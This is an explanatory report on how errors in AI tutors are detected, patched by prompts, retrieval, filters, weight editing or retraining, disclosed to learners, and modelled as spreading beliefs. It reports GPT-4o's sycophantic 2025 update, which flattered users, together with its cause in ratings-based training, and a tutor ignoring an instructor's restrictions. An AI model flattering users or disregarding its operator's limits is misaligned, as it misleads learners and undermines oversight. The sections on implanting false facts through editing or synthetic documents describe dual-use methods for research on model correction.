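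Both successes also depended on someone having a reason to look. Wikipedia's patrollers routinely check recent changes, and Tjio was counting chromosomes for cancer research. Without such a reason, even an error that is easy to see can last for decades.

Correcting an AI tutor is more like editing Wikipedia than retracting a paper, because the next student to ask gets the new answer. But a student who asked last week may still believe the old one, like someone who read on Wikipedia in 2010 that coatis are also called "Brazilian aardvarks" and never saw the correction.

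These lessons rest on a few selected cases. Historians write about the chromosome count because someone corrected it, and nobody can list the numbers in today's textbooks that are still wrong. With one famous success and a handful of failures, almost any difference between them can look like the reason the correction worked. The chromosome count was also a single whole number in a small field, which may have mattered more than the photographs. Planted errors are a fairer test, because the researcher chooses them before knowing which will survive. In Magnus's first test, half of the planted errors were still there two days later.

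## Finding and patching errors in deployed tutors

Before a developer can correct an AI tutor, someone has to find the mistake. A change that fixes one answer can also make others worse, and some students may be using copies of the model that the developer doesn't control.

### How many answers to check

Sporadic errors take many checks to find. If a tutor makes an error in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error that occurs in 0.1% of answers, a tester needs 2,995 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Dividing 3 by the error rate approximates this number, giving 3,000.

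By the same formula, a tester who checks 300 answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%.

A single question can reveal a systematic error, but it is hard to think of the right one. Asking the tutor whether astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, for example, shows at once whether it repeats that myth. If a tutor has one systematic error in a curriculum of 10,000 points, a tester who picks points at random has to check 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. An expert who knows which myths are common could find it with far fewer checks.

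### Reports from learners

A popular tutor has so many users that its developer can get useful reports even if very few of them report errors. If a new mistake reaches 300,000 learners in a week and one in 10,000 reports it, the developer gets 30 reports.

The developer then has to spot those 30 complaints among the 20,000 that might arrive in a normal week. That total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √20,000, or 141, so nobody would notice 30 more. But if software sorts the complaints into 1,000 topics with about 20 each, each topic's count has a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so a jump from 20 to 50 complaints about the seasons would stand out.

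Sorting user reports is harder when users describe the same problem in different ways, or different problems in the same way. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, these reports were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". The company began investigating in late August, after the complaints became more frequent, and found three separate bugs.

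Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users reported very different symptoms because three unrelated changes had affected different groups at different times. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

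Students often can't test an AI explanation the way programmers can test code by running it. In a small course described in *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), seven of 18 students said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong.

Many reports will also be mistaken. Suppose a tutor gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. Learners report 15% of the wrong answers, as in the experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot, and 0.5% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the developer would get 15 reports of real errors and about 500 complaints about correct answers, so only about 3% of the reports would be right. The share would be even lower in ordinary use, where learners aren't paid a bonus for reporting.

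An error present since a tutor's launch is especially easy to miss because it never causes a jump in complaints. Complaints about it arrive at a low, steady rate that looks normal for the topic. To find the error, someone has to read the complaints and check them against a reliable source.

### Teachers, experts and other models

Teachers can catch errors that students miss, but only by spending time on each answer. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that answered questions on the forum of a large calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Students saw each answer almost immediately, and the instructor reviewed it within 24 hours.

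The instructor approved 26.3% of the answers unchanged, edited 1.4%, added a comment to 27.6% and deleted 44.7%. Most deleted answers contained no factual error but had other problems, such as being too complicated or answering a different question from the one the student meant. A developer who counted deletions as errors would greatly overestimate how often the tutor was wrong.

Before the launch, five calculus instructors had marked the tutor's answers to 150 representative questions. They judged 75.3% fully correct and another 12% mostly correct, leaving about 19 wrong. They warned that the errors were usually subtle, so students working alone might miss them.

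Expert audits like this are slow. The course instructor took about three and a half hours to assess one model's answers to 40 questions, or just over five minutes each. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take more than six working weeks. American students send ChatGPT 460 million messages about schoolwork in a peak week, and checking every reply would take about a million full-time reviewers.

Experts are more useful when they agree on the right answers to a fixed set of questions about likely systematic errors. A developer can then put those questions, in several wordings, to every new version of the tutor. A teacher who discovers a new myth can add a question about it, which every later version must also answer correctly.

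Another model can check far more answers, though it may share the tutor's mistakes. When Barghorn and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the same 150 answers, it marked as incorrect about ten that the instructors had judged fully correct. It also gave full marks for correctness to about six of the 19 that the instructors had judged incorrect.

| Method | Errors it finds best | Errors it tends to miss | Cost |
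|---|---|---|---|
| Learner reports | new errors that surprise many people | plausible errors, and those present since launch | cheap to collect, expensive to sort |
| Teacher review | subtle errors in one course | errors that the teacher believes too | minutes for every answer |
| Expert audit of fixed questions | systematic errors on known weak points | myths that nobody put on the list; rare sporadic errors | minutes per question for each version |
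| Checking by another model | frequent sporadic errors | errors that both models make | very little per answer |

### What goes wrong in teacher-made chatbots

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how tutors fail in ordinary use. It draws on conversations with chatbots that college teachers built by writing instructions on Playlab, a non-profit platform. The main analysis covers 900 conversations between 35 chatbots and their intended users, mostly students.

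The researchers listed 29 kinds of failure and had a language model check each conversation for all of them. They found incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations. Chatbots much more often skipped a step the teacher had required (53.8%) or overloaded the learner with information or questions (37.1%). They broke an explicit restriction in 16.6% of conversations.

The marking model agreed closely with two human markers on a sample of 45 conversations (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But if 10% of those conversations contained incorrect content, that is only four or five conversations, so the sample gives little evidence of how well the model recognises factual errors.

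Teachers who build their own chatbots usually have too few conversations to find errors on their own. Half of the 35 chatbots had fewer than ten. If an error appears in one conversation in ten, a teacher who carefully reads ten conversations still has about a 35% chance of missing it. If it appears in one in 100, the chance is about 90%. A platform that pooled conversations from all its chatbots could spot such errors much sooner, if the chatbots run on the same model.

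Liu and colleagues also tested a repair. They kept each teacher's instructions but surrounded them with extra ones, which included asking for one thing at a time and checking claims against the available evidence. The software also listed what the teacher wanted the learner to do and showed the list to the model at every turn. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 American college students to use either the original or the repaired version of one of ten chatbots.

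The repaired chatbots gave incorrect content in 2.1% of conversations, down from 10.3%, a drop of 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 14.1). They still skipped a step in 32.2% of conversations, down from 43.9%. They gave away the answer too early in 9.8%, up from 6.0%, though that difference could be due to chance.

The students were paid to play a role, typically for eight minutes, and the researchers didn't test what they learned. The drop in incorrect content may also come mostly from fewer sporadic errors. An instruction to check its reasoning can help a tutor that is able to produce the right answer but made a slip. It is less likely to help one that has learned a myth, and a marking model that has learned the same myth wouldn't count the error in either version of the tutor.

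### Six places to apply a patch

The table compares the ways a developer or operator can patch the tutor once someone has confirmed an error. The times for filters and further training are rough estimates.

| Patch | Who can apply it | Time to take effect | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | operator or developer | minutes | one product | can affect unrelated answers |
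| Corrected reference text | whoever runs the collection | minutes | products that search the collection | the search may not find it |
| Output filter | operator or developer | hours to days | one product | blocks some correct answers |
| Edited fact | whoever holds the weights | seconds, plus testing | products that use the edited copy | implied facts often stay wrong |
| Further training | whoever holds the weights | weeks | products that move to the new version | can change behavior unexpectedly |
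| Return to an earlier version | developer | about a day | products that the developer switches back | the earlier version may have the same error |

### Instructions and reference texts

Adding an instruction is the quickest patch. If a tutor has learned the old chromosome count, for example, the operator could add, "Human body cells normally contain 46 chromosomes, not 48."

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how firmly a model holds on to a fact introduced by instruction. The test used 24 false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A persuasive instruction led the model to apply such facts in related tasks, including writing code for a smart oven, but the model often gave them up when another model argued against them.

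A student who insists that humans have 48 chromosomes might get a tutor to return to that error even after it has been patched to say 46. A true correction like this one should hold better than a false one, though, because the right number probably appeared many times in the tutor's training text.

Instructions can also have side effects. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between certain steps of its work. The limit measurably reduced the quality of its code, and the company removed it four days later, LeadDev reports.

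OpenAI used an instruction to suppress a stranger problem, which was that its models, beginning with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The habit didn't lower any test score, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In its coding tool, the company told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, trolls, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports. The same instruction in a biology tutor might keep a useful example about pigeons out of a lesson on evolution.

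Some teachers can't get a tutor to follow their instructions. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 36% of instructors described technical trouble or repeated adjustments. One changed the instructions several times, but the tutor "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

Developers can correct many more facts by editing the reference texts that a tutor searches than by giving it a list of instructions. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tried to update five small models with more than 500,000 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata, a public database. When the models could look up the updates, they answered the same questions almost perfectly. They got 79% right when the researchers reworded the questions, and 66% when the researchers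 rewrote them in the style of a character such as a pirate. Looking up the updates at most doubled the time an answer took.

The models did much worse on questions that required combining two updates. The software found both facts it needed only 10% of the time, largely because such questions don't mention the fact that connects them. For example, a student who asks how many chromosomes a sperm cell has doesn't mention body cells, so a search might miss a correction about body cells.

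### Filtering answers before students see them

An output filter checks each answer and blocks or rewrites those that contain a known error. The simplest kind looks for certain words, but a filter that blocked "48 chromosomes" would also block a correct statement about chimpanzees, which have 48, and an explanation of why biologists once thought humans did too.

A second model can judge the meaning of an answer, but if errors are rare, even an accurate model will block many correct answers for each error it catches. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly blocks 1% of correct ones. If the tutor gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, the second model will block nine wrong answers and about 100 correct ones in every 10,000. A filter for one known error can block fewer correct answers if it checks only answers about that topic.

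The marks that o4-mini gave the EPFL tutor suggest that a general filter would be less accurate than this. As a filter, o4-mini would have blocked about 9% (10 of 113) of the answers that the instructors considered fully correct. Blocking might still be worthwhile if the tutor passed doubtful answers to a teacher instead of leaving the student with nothing.

### Editing a stored fact

Fact editing changes a few of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers found that some layers of a language model work a bit like a lookup table. When the model processes "human body cells", it produces a list of numbers called a key, k. The layer multiplies k by its weights W, and the result helps the model retrieve facts about those cells.

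An early method called ROME works out which result v would make the model answer 46, then changes the weights to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1.

Multiplying out gives W′k = v, as intended. But if a student words the question differently, the model may produce another key, k′, and the edit changes the layer's result by only uᵀk′ times the intended amount. If uᵀk′ is 0.3, the tutor may still answer 48. If an unrelated question has a similar key, its answer can change too. A later method, MEMIT, spreads such edits across several layers so it can change many facts at once.

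Researchers reported success rates of about 96% for these and other methods, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual tests were too easy. The tests fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it answered, and cut off its output at the correct answer's length. For an answer like "Horacio Coppola", the model could get the first name wrong and still receive "Horacio" as a hint for the surname.

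When models had to write the whole answer themselves, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of one model's errors. The average is low partly because one method corrected just 1%, while ROME corrected 58.5%. After 1,000 edits to the same model, the average success rate was about 10%.

Newer methods do better. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, introduced one called GLIME. It trains the model on each new fact along with a few earlier edits and some unrelated examples of good and bad answers. It also removes from each change G the part that would disturb earlier edits, using

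G̃ = G(I − BBᵀ),

where the columns of B are the directions in which those edits changed the weights. The table compares GLIME with two other methods after 1,000 edits to a small Llama model, when the model had to write its own answers.

| Test | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1% | 60% | 83% |
| Other wordings | 1% | 51% | 80% |
| Multiple-choice questions about the fact | 0% | 43% | 63% |
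| Questions that need several steps | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Unrelated answers preserved | 1% | 21% | 38% |

GLIME largely solves the problem of other wordings on this set of questions, but it scored only 60% on a second set. Implied facts are still a serious weakness. A tutor edited this way would probably say that human body cells have 46 chromosomes, but it might still tell students that a sperm cell has 24.

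*SUIT* (2025) found the same gap after single edits. With the two better methods it tested, an edit always carried over to questions that used another name for the same subject, but it carried over to facts that followed logically from the edit only 21% to 26% of the time.

The last row of the table probably exaggerates the damage to unrelated answers. Another method in the study, GRACE, left the model's scores on five general tests unchanged but scored only 71% on this measure. GLIME lowered a score for following instructions from 53% to 49% and slightly raised one for mathematics.

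An edit with GLIME takes about nine seconds, but Jung and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, much smaller than the leading chatbots, and only on facts unrelated to one another. School subjects are full of related facts, so a developer who edited one fact would have to test many others.

### Further training

Further training on new text that contains the correction adjusts more of the model. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each of their false facts, including imitation news articles and textbooks, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After training on this mix, the model applied most of the false facts to related questions and kept giving them as true when challenged. When they edited the model with AlphaEdit instead, it mostly did neither.

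This is encouraging for developers who want a correction to last, though writing 40,000 documents for one fact is a lot of work. It may also explain why a myth repeated across thousands of web pages could be hard to correct by arguing with a tutor. The method was less reliable for claims that plainly contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

Thede and colleagues found that ordinary further training matched or beat specialised fact editing when many changes were needed. The further training worked well for about the first 100,000 updates but then got worse. Averaging the newly trained weights with earlier ones after each batch made the improvement last.

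Developers usually combine a correction with many other changes and test the result before releasing it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, about one every ten weeks. A student might wait two months for a correction that depended on the next update. An update can also introduce new problems, as one of OpenAI's did in April 2025.

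### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, and by the next day all ChatGPT users had it. The new version was much too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then watched early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday was sure that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that on Tuesday, April 29, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would follow.

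Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

User feedback was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had begun training the model to earn more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A tutor trained this way might learn to praise a student's mistake, and the student's thumbs-up would then count as evidence that the tutor had answered well.

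The case also shows how quickly a central fix can work. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI returned them to the earlier version within about two days of recognising the problem. A textbook correction may have to wait up to three years for the next edition, and students can keep using the old one after that. Even the Claude Code problems, which began with a change on March 4, 2026, were over by April 20, less than seven weeks later, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

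With a central fix, learners also don't have to look for a correction, and the developer doesn't have to persuade dozens of authors to make one, the way critics of the Genovese story had to.

But users noticed the flattery because it appeared in conversations on every subject. A wrong number of chromosomes would appear in only a few conversations, and most of those students would have no reason to doubt it. Fixing the error might still take a day, but finding it could take years, as it did in print. Returning to an earlier version also wouldn't remove a myth the model learned from its original training text, since all the earlier versions would probably contain it.

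### Copies that a patch doesn't reach

Patching one product can leave the same error in others. The changes that made Claude Code's work worse didn't affect companies that used Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets other software send questions to the model. Likewise, correcting an instruction in Claude Code or ChatGPT wouldn't fix errors in a separate tutoring product that uses the same model with its own instructions.

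Products can also stay on an old model after the developer has released a better one. When Liu and colleagues exported their data, nearly all the chatbots that used a Claude model ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nearly all those that used a GPT model ran on GPT-5.4. OpenAI already had newer models, and the researchers used some of them for their analysis. A correction that OpenAI made only in those newer models wouldn't reach a teacher's chatbot until someone switched the chatbot to one of them.

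Downloaded models are harder for the original developer to patch. The EPFL team built its calculus tutor from a DeepSeek model that anyone can download, trained it on the course's questions and answers, and published the result. If DeepSeek corrected an error in its original model, the correction would not reach EPFL's tutor or any copies of it.

EPFL could make its own repairs because it ran its own copy of the tutor. The team met the instructor every week to discuss problems, and the instructor could adjust the tutor's instructions for each type of question. A small school without such a team would probably have to wait for someone else to publish a corrected version, and then find out about it.

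### Telling learners who got the wrong answer

Patching a tutor doesn't correct what earlier students learned from it, and it is hard to find a provider that has told individual learners its tutor taught them something false. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained the problem in two public posts and promised to announce future changes more openly, but it didn't describe contacting the people who had received bad advice. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers, which shows that a company can act on every affected account at once. The reset compensated people for poor service but didn't tell them which of the answers they had received were wrong.

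A provider that keeps conversations could search them for a known error and find the students who received it. Privacy protections make this harder. Willison's blog post about the 2025 bugs, *Anthropic*, quotes the company as explaining that its controls limit when engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits protected users but also slowed the search for the bugs. A learner's report is therefore also useful because it can give engineers access to the conversation in which the error occurred.

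Software could search the conversations that the provider still has and notify each affected student without any employee reading them. If an error lasted a year, questions about it arrived at a steady rate, and the provider deleted conversations after 30 days, the software could identify only about 8% of the affected conversations. Keeping conversations longer would let the provider notify more students, but would expose more of what children write to a tutor if someone stole the data. European data protection law also generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need for a stated purpose.

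Some tutors can't identify their users. Students in the *EduWild* study reached the chatbots through anonymous links, without accounts, so neither the teachers nor the researchers could have written to individual users afterwards. A teacher could still announce a correction to the whole class.

A provider could also show a correction to everyone who opens the tutor, which requires no records of who asked what. Most people who saw it would never have received the error, but they could still learn from a short text that names the mistake and explains the right answer. A notice placed in the conversation where the error occurred would reach some of the learners who did receive it. In *EduWild*, 12.4% of the students' conversations resumed after a break of more than half an hour.

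EPFL's forum comes closest to solving the problem. When the instructor corrects an answer with a comment, the student who asked and any classmates reading the thread can see the comment directly below the answer. An error can still mislead a student for up to a day, and 39% of the forum users who answered a survey trusted the tutor enough to use its answers without always checking them. If the instructor deletes an answer instead of commenting on it, a student who has already read it may never find out why it disappeared.

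## An estimate of how far an error could spread

The damage from a tutor's error depends heavily on how long it takes someone to notice, which could be days or decades. A rough calculation can show how much that delay matters compared with the number of learners or how readily they believe the tutor. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is more useful for comparing cases than for predicting outcomes.

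### The equation

Suppose a tutor teaches that human body cells have 48 chromosomes instead of 46. The number of people who believe this grows as students learn it from the tutor, and as believers pass it on, for example when a teacher puts it on a worksheet. It shrinks as believers learn the right number. If B is the number of people who hold the error, then

dB/dt = L·e·(1 − d) + (s − c)·B.

L is the number of learners who meet the topic through the tutor each year, and e is the chance that the tutor gives the wrong answer. Of the learners who see the wrong answer, a share d reject it or learn the right one immediately. Each year, people who believe the error pass it to new people at a rate s and learn the right answer at a rate c. For example, if s is 0.15, 100 people who believe the error pass it to about 15 new people in a year.

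A patch reduces e to zero, which leaves only (s − c)·B. The error then dies out if c is greater than s, and persists otherwise.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Learners per year, L | 10 million | assumed |
| Chance of a sporadic error, e | 0.1% | measured, in one trial |
| Chance of a systematic error, e | 100% | assumed, from the definition |
| Share who reject the error, d | 15% | measured, but as reporting |
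| Time until the patch | 30 days or 10 years | assumed |
| Correction rate, c | 0.2 per year | borrowed from print |
| Secondary spread, s | 0 or 0.15 per year | assumed |

The sporadic rate is roughly the share of LearnLM's messages in which tutors found a factual error, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. It covers all of LearnLM's messages, so the rate for a particular topic could be much higher or lower.

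The value of d comes from a single experiment with the faulty statistics chatbot, in which learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News. Learners may have disbelieved errors they didn't report, so d could be higher. But the errors cut learners' practice scores by at least half, so if the extra wrong answers reflected false beliefs, d could be at most 50%. Students at home, who get no bonus for reporting errors, might reject fewer of them.

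The correction rate is close to the rate at which Wikipedia's editors fixed citations of retracted papers. Half of those citations lasted more than 3.7 years, which corresponds to a yearly rate of (ln 2)/3.7, or about 0.19. People may change their minds faster or slower than editors fix pages.

### Three cases

Ignoring s and c at first, the equation gives these totals:

- A sporadic error misleads 10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.85 = 8,500 people a year.
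- A systematic error that the developer patches after 30 days misleads 10,000,000 × 0.85 × 30/365, or about 700,000 people.
- A systematic error that nobody notices for ten years misleads 85 million.

A systematic error misleads about 23,000 people a day, so in 30 days it misleads as many people as the sporadic error would in 82 years.

The 30-day figure assumes that students ask about chromosomes at a steady rate all year. If every school taught the topic in September, an error that lasted all month would mislead 8.5 million students, while the same error in July would mislead almost none.

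The 85 million includes everyone the tutor misled over the ten years, but many of them would have learned the right number before the end. With c at 0.2 and no secondary spread, about 37 million would still hold the error after ten years. With secondary spread at s = 0.15, that rises to about 67 million.

### After the patch

Once the developer has patched the tutor, the number of holders halves every ln 2/(c − s) years. With c = 0.2 and s = 0, halving takes about 3.5 years. With s = 0.15, it takes about 14 years, even though holders still learn the right answer faster than they spread the wrong one.

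A few teachers could be enough to bring s to 0.15, even though most students will probably never teach anyone how many chromosomes humans have. Suppose a teacher who holds the error teaches it to 100 new students a year and 85 believe it. If one holder in 425 is such a teacher, s is 85/425 = 0.2, which cancels out the corrections. The real effect would be smaller, because some of those students would already hold the error and others would check with the patched tutor.

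The patched tutor could also correct people it had misled. If 10% of the people who hold the error return to the topic each year and accept the new answer, c rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With s at 0.15, the halving time falls from 14 years to 4.6.

If s is greater than c, the equation predicts endless growth, which is impossible in a finite population. For a population of N people, a simple correction is to multiply s by 1 − B/N, the share who don't yet hold the error. The number of holders then settles at N(1 − c/s). With s = 0.25 and c = 0.2, a fifth of the population would hold the error indefinitely.

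People also differ in how quickly they learn the right number, so the equation, which uses a single correction rate, probably underestimates how long the last believers remain. Suppose half of the people who hold the error are biology students who learn the right number at a rate of 0.39 a year, and the other half have left school and learn it at a rate of 0.01. The average rate is still 0.2, but about 44% of the whole group would hold the error after 14 years, compared with 6% if everyone had the average rate.

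### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from a systematic error that the developer patches after one year, with s at 0.15 and c at 0.2. In that case, about 5.0 million people would still believe the error ten years after the patch. Each row changes only one input, over a range that is also a guess.

| Input changed | Range | People who hold the error ten years after the patch |
|---|---|---|
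| Chance of the error, e | 0.1% to 100% | 5,000 to 5.0 million |
| Learners per year, L | 1 million to 100 million | 0.5 million to 50 million |
| Time until the patch | 30 days to 10 years | 0.4 million to 41 million |
| Correction rate, c | 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.6 million to 14 million |
| Secondary spread, s | 0 to 0.25 | 1.0 million to 14 million |
| Share who reject the error, d | 50% to 0% | 3.0 million to 5.9 million |

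Whether the error is sporadic or systematic makes the biggest difference to the estimate. For systematic errors, the number of learners and the time until the patch matter about equally, but a developer has much more control over the time. The evidence for d is weak, but this matters little because even a large change in d only doubles the result.

Over longer periods, the balance between s and c matters most. Fifty years after the patch, the same range for s gives estimates from about 350 holders to 106 million.

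### The same error in textbooks

A textbook usually takes longer to correct than a tutor but reaches fewer people. OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks at Rice University, generally adds corrections reported from March through October to the online book for the spring semester, according to its page *When do you publish revisions?*. A reported error could therefore remain for about two to ten months. OpenStax updates the PDF and print versions once a year if there are substantial changes.

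The publisher's library of more than 80 titles has reached 43.3 million learners since 2012, according to Rice University's *OpenStax surpasses $3B in student savings, grows beyond textbooks*. That is around 3 million a year, so no single title comes close to the 10 million learners assumed for the tutor.

Suppose a textbook has 500,000 readers a year and the publisher takes six months to correct an error. With the same d, the book misleads about 210,000 students in that time, fewer than the tutor misleads in 30 days. Because the tutor has 20 times as many learners, its developer has to fix the error 20 times as fast, in about nine days, for the tutor to mislead no more students than the book.

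But a tutor used by 10 million people replaces many textbooks. If 20 such books have copied the error, they mislead 8.5 million students a year, just as the tutor does. Suppose each publisher revises its book every three years, at different times, and corrects the error at the next revision. The books would then mislead about 13 million more students over an average wait of a year and a half. If only half of the remaining books drop the error at each revision, which is roughly what happened with the Genovese story, the total rises to 38 million. The tutor misleads 700,000 more students if its developer fixes the error within 30 days of someone pointing it out.

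A recent case from the Indian state of Odisha shows how slowly even a determined government replaces printed books. *Odisha Textbooks Found With 1,678 Errors* (Rout, 2026) reports that the state issued 55 new textbooks in 2026 and printed 29.6 million copies for 5.3 million students in eight grades. One book put Odisha's Niyamgiri hills in another state. Most of the errors were less serious, and officials counted 1,075 mistakes of spelling, grammar and typing but only five of fact or concept.

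State officials first refused to withdraw the books and promised corrected editions for the 2027–28 school year, according to OrissaPOST's *Despite errors, govt rules out textbook withdrawal*. On July 1, the Odisha Government (2026) announced that it would give every student a new set as soon as possible. The head of a parents' federation, quoted by The Wire, expected printing and distribution to take three months each.

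By November 20, the state had handed out 7.8 million revised books, according to OrissaPOST's *Odisha govt distributes 77.87 lakh revised textbooks to school students* (2026). That is about a quarter of the original print run after nearly five months. Teachers got a 115-page list of corrections much sooner, but some students may have kept reading the wrong version at home.

An error in one class's book would reach about 660,000 Odisha students in a year and, with d at 15%, mislead about 560,000 of them. That is fewer than the tutor would mislead in 30 days. Errors in the books and errors from AI may not be entirely separate, since officials and educators partly blamed AI-assisted translation for the mistakes in the books.

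### Published estimates

The best-known estimate concerns Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi checked the summaries for 4,326 searches in February 2026 and found 91% accurate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so Oumi calculated that AI Overviews gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

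Multiplying 5 trillion searches a year by a 9% error rate and dividing by 8,760 hours gives about 51 million wrong summaries an hour. This estimate assumes that every search produces a summary and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions. Google objected that the test didn't reflect what people search for and contained wrong answers of its own.

Even a perfect count of wrong answers would give only L × e, because it leaves out how many people believe them. The data analyst Stephen Punwasi asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the summary said there were no credible reports of his death, although a news headline about it appeared just below. A student using a tutor often has no such headline to check the answer against, so the share who reject a wrong answer may be lower.

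Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, made a more careful estimate for a different harm. They estimated how many conversations with US users involved a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They multiplied estimates of weekly users by OpenAI's figure for the share who have conversations about these subjects (0.15%) and by the share of poor responses. This gave about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

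The share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to a third, but the number of bad ones rose because total use tripled. A tutor could likewise become more accurate but mislead more people.

Mengesha and colleagues also suggest expressing the uncertainty in an estimate X as a factor u, so that its 95% range runs from X/u to X × u. If L and the time until the patch are each independently uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of exp(√2 × ln 10), or about 26. The 95% range around the 700,000 people in the 30-day case then runs from 27,000 to 18 million.

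Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate when the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100. By that rule, the 700,000 figure illustrates how the inputs combine but is too uncertain to quote as a forecast.

### Published models of spread

The closest published counterpart to the equation comes from Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*. They track how far people's beliefs are from the truth on average, not how many people hold one particular error. People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Conversation and sharing multiply errors by α, and checking or forgetting removes a share δ in each period. If the AI's own error stays constant, errors among people remain limited only if

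α(1 − δ)(1 − μ) < 1.

This plays the same role as requiring c > s. For example, if α = 1.5, δ = 0.2 and μ = 0.3, the left side is 0.84 and the errors level off.

The model also covers an AI that keeps retraining on what people say. The condition then becomes stricter, because the left side gains the term (1 − δ)μ, the share of the AI's error that reaches people. In the example this adds 0.24, for a total of 1.08, so errors grow from one period to the next. Removing a third of the AI's error before it reaches people would bring the total down to 1, and removing more would make errors shrink.

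Bos and Bosi derive their equations for beliefs close to the truth, so the model can predict whether small errors will start to grow but not how large they will become. As with the lock-in model, the feedback is probably weak for most school subjects.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues found a similar tipping point in science in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016). Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests of a false claim, and 50 wrongly support it. Journals publish all 50 but only 10% of the other 950, so readers see 50 results for the claim and 95 against. If a true claim would pass such a test 60% of the time, each supporting result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each contrary result multiplies them by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. Readers who don't allow for the missing results will become more confident in the false claim. If journals publish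 20% of the contrary results instead, the same readers will reject it.

Because of the tipping point, a modest increase in visible corrections can sometimes determine whether an error survives. Below that point, demanding more evidence may not help, because most contrary evidence never appears.

Simulations with language models give some hints about secondary spread, but not a value for s. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote articles in rounds from a mixture of true and false accounts. One version used each round's articles as sources for the next, while the other used outside texts in their place. By the fifth round, reusing articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points compared with using outside texts, but had lowered the share endorsing it by 8.33 points.

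An article might say that some sources give 48 chromosomes and others 46. It doesn't endorse the wrong number, 48, but it still passes it on to the next writer. Counting only the texts that assert an error would therefore underestimate how widely the error is still available. The simulation resembles a subject on which most sources are still wrong, because three quarters of its outside accounts were false.

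Errors can spread even among models that reject them when asked directly. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models accepted at most 9.1% of false claims when answering alone. After interacting with other AI agents, they accepted 33.7% to 96.0%. People may behave quite differently, but the result suggests that a tutor that passes a test of common myths may not resist them in every setting.

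*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) is broader, with equations for human skill, model skill, demand for AI answers, and the size and quality of a shared archive. Depending on the inputs, knowledge can grow, stagnate, oscillate or collapse. The paper measures quality as an average over the archive, so it can't show how long any single error lasts.

### What providers could release

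Mengesha and colleagues could make their estimate only because OpenAI had published figures on the relevant conversations, and they name missing data as the main limit on such work. Reporting laws won't supply that data for tutors. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and it doesn't require companies to publish the reports.

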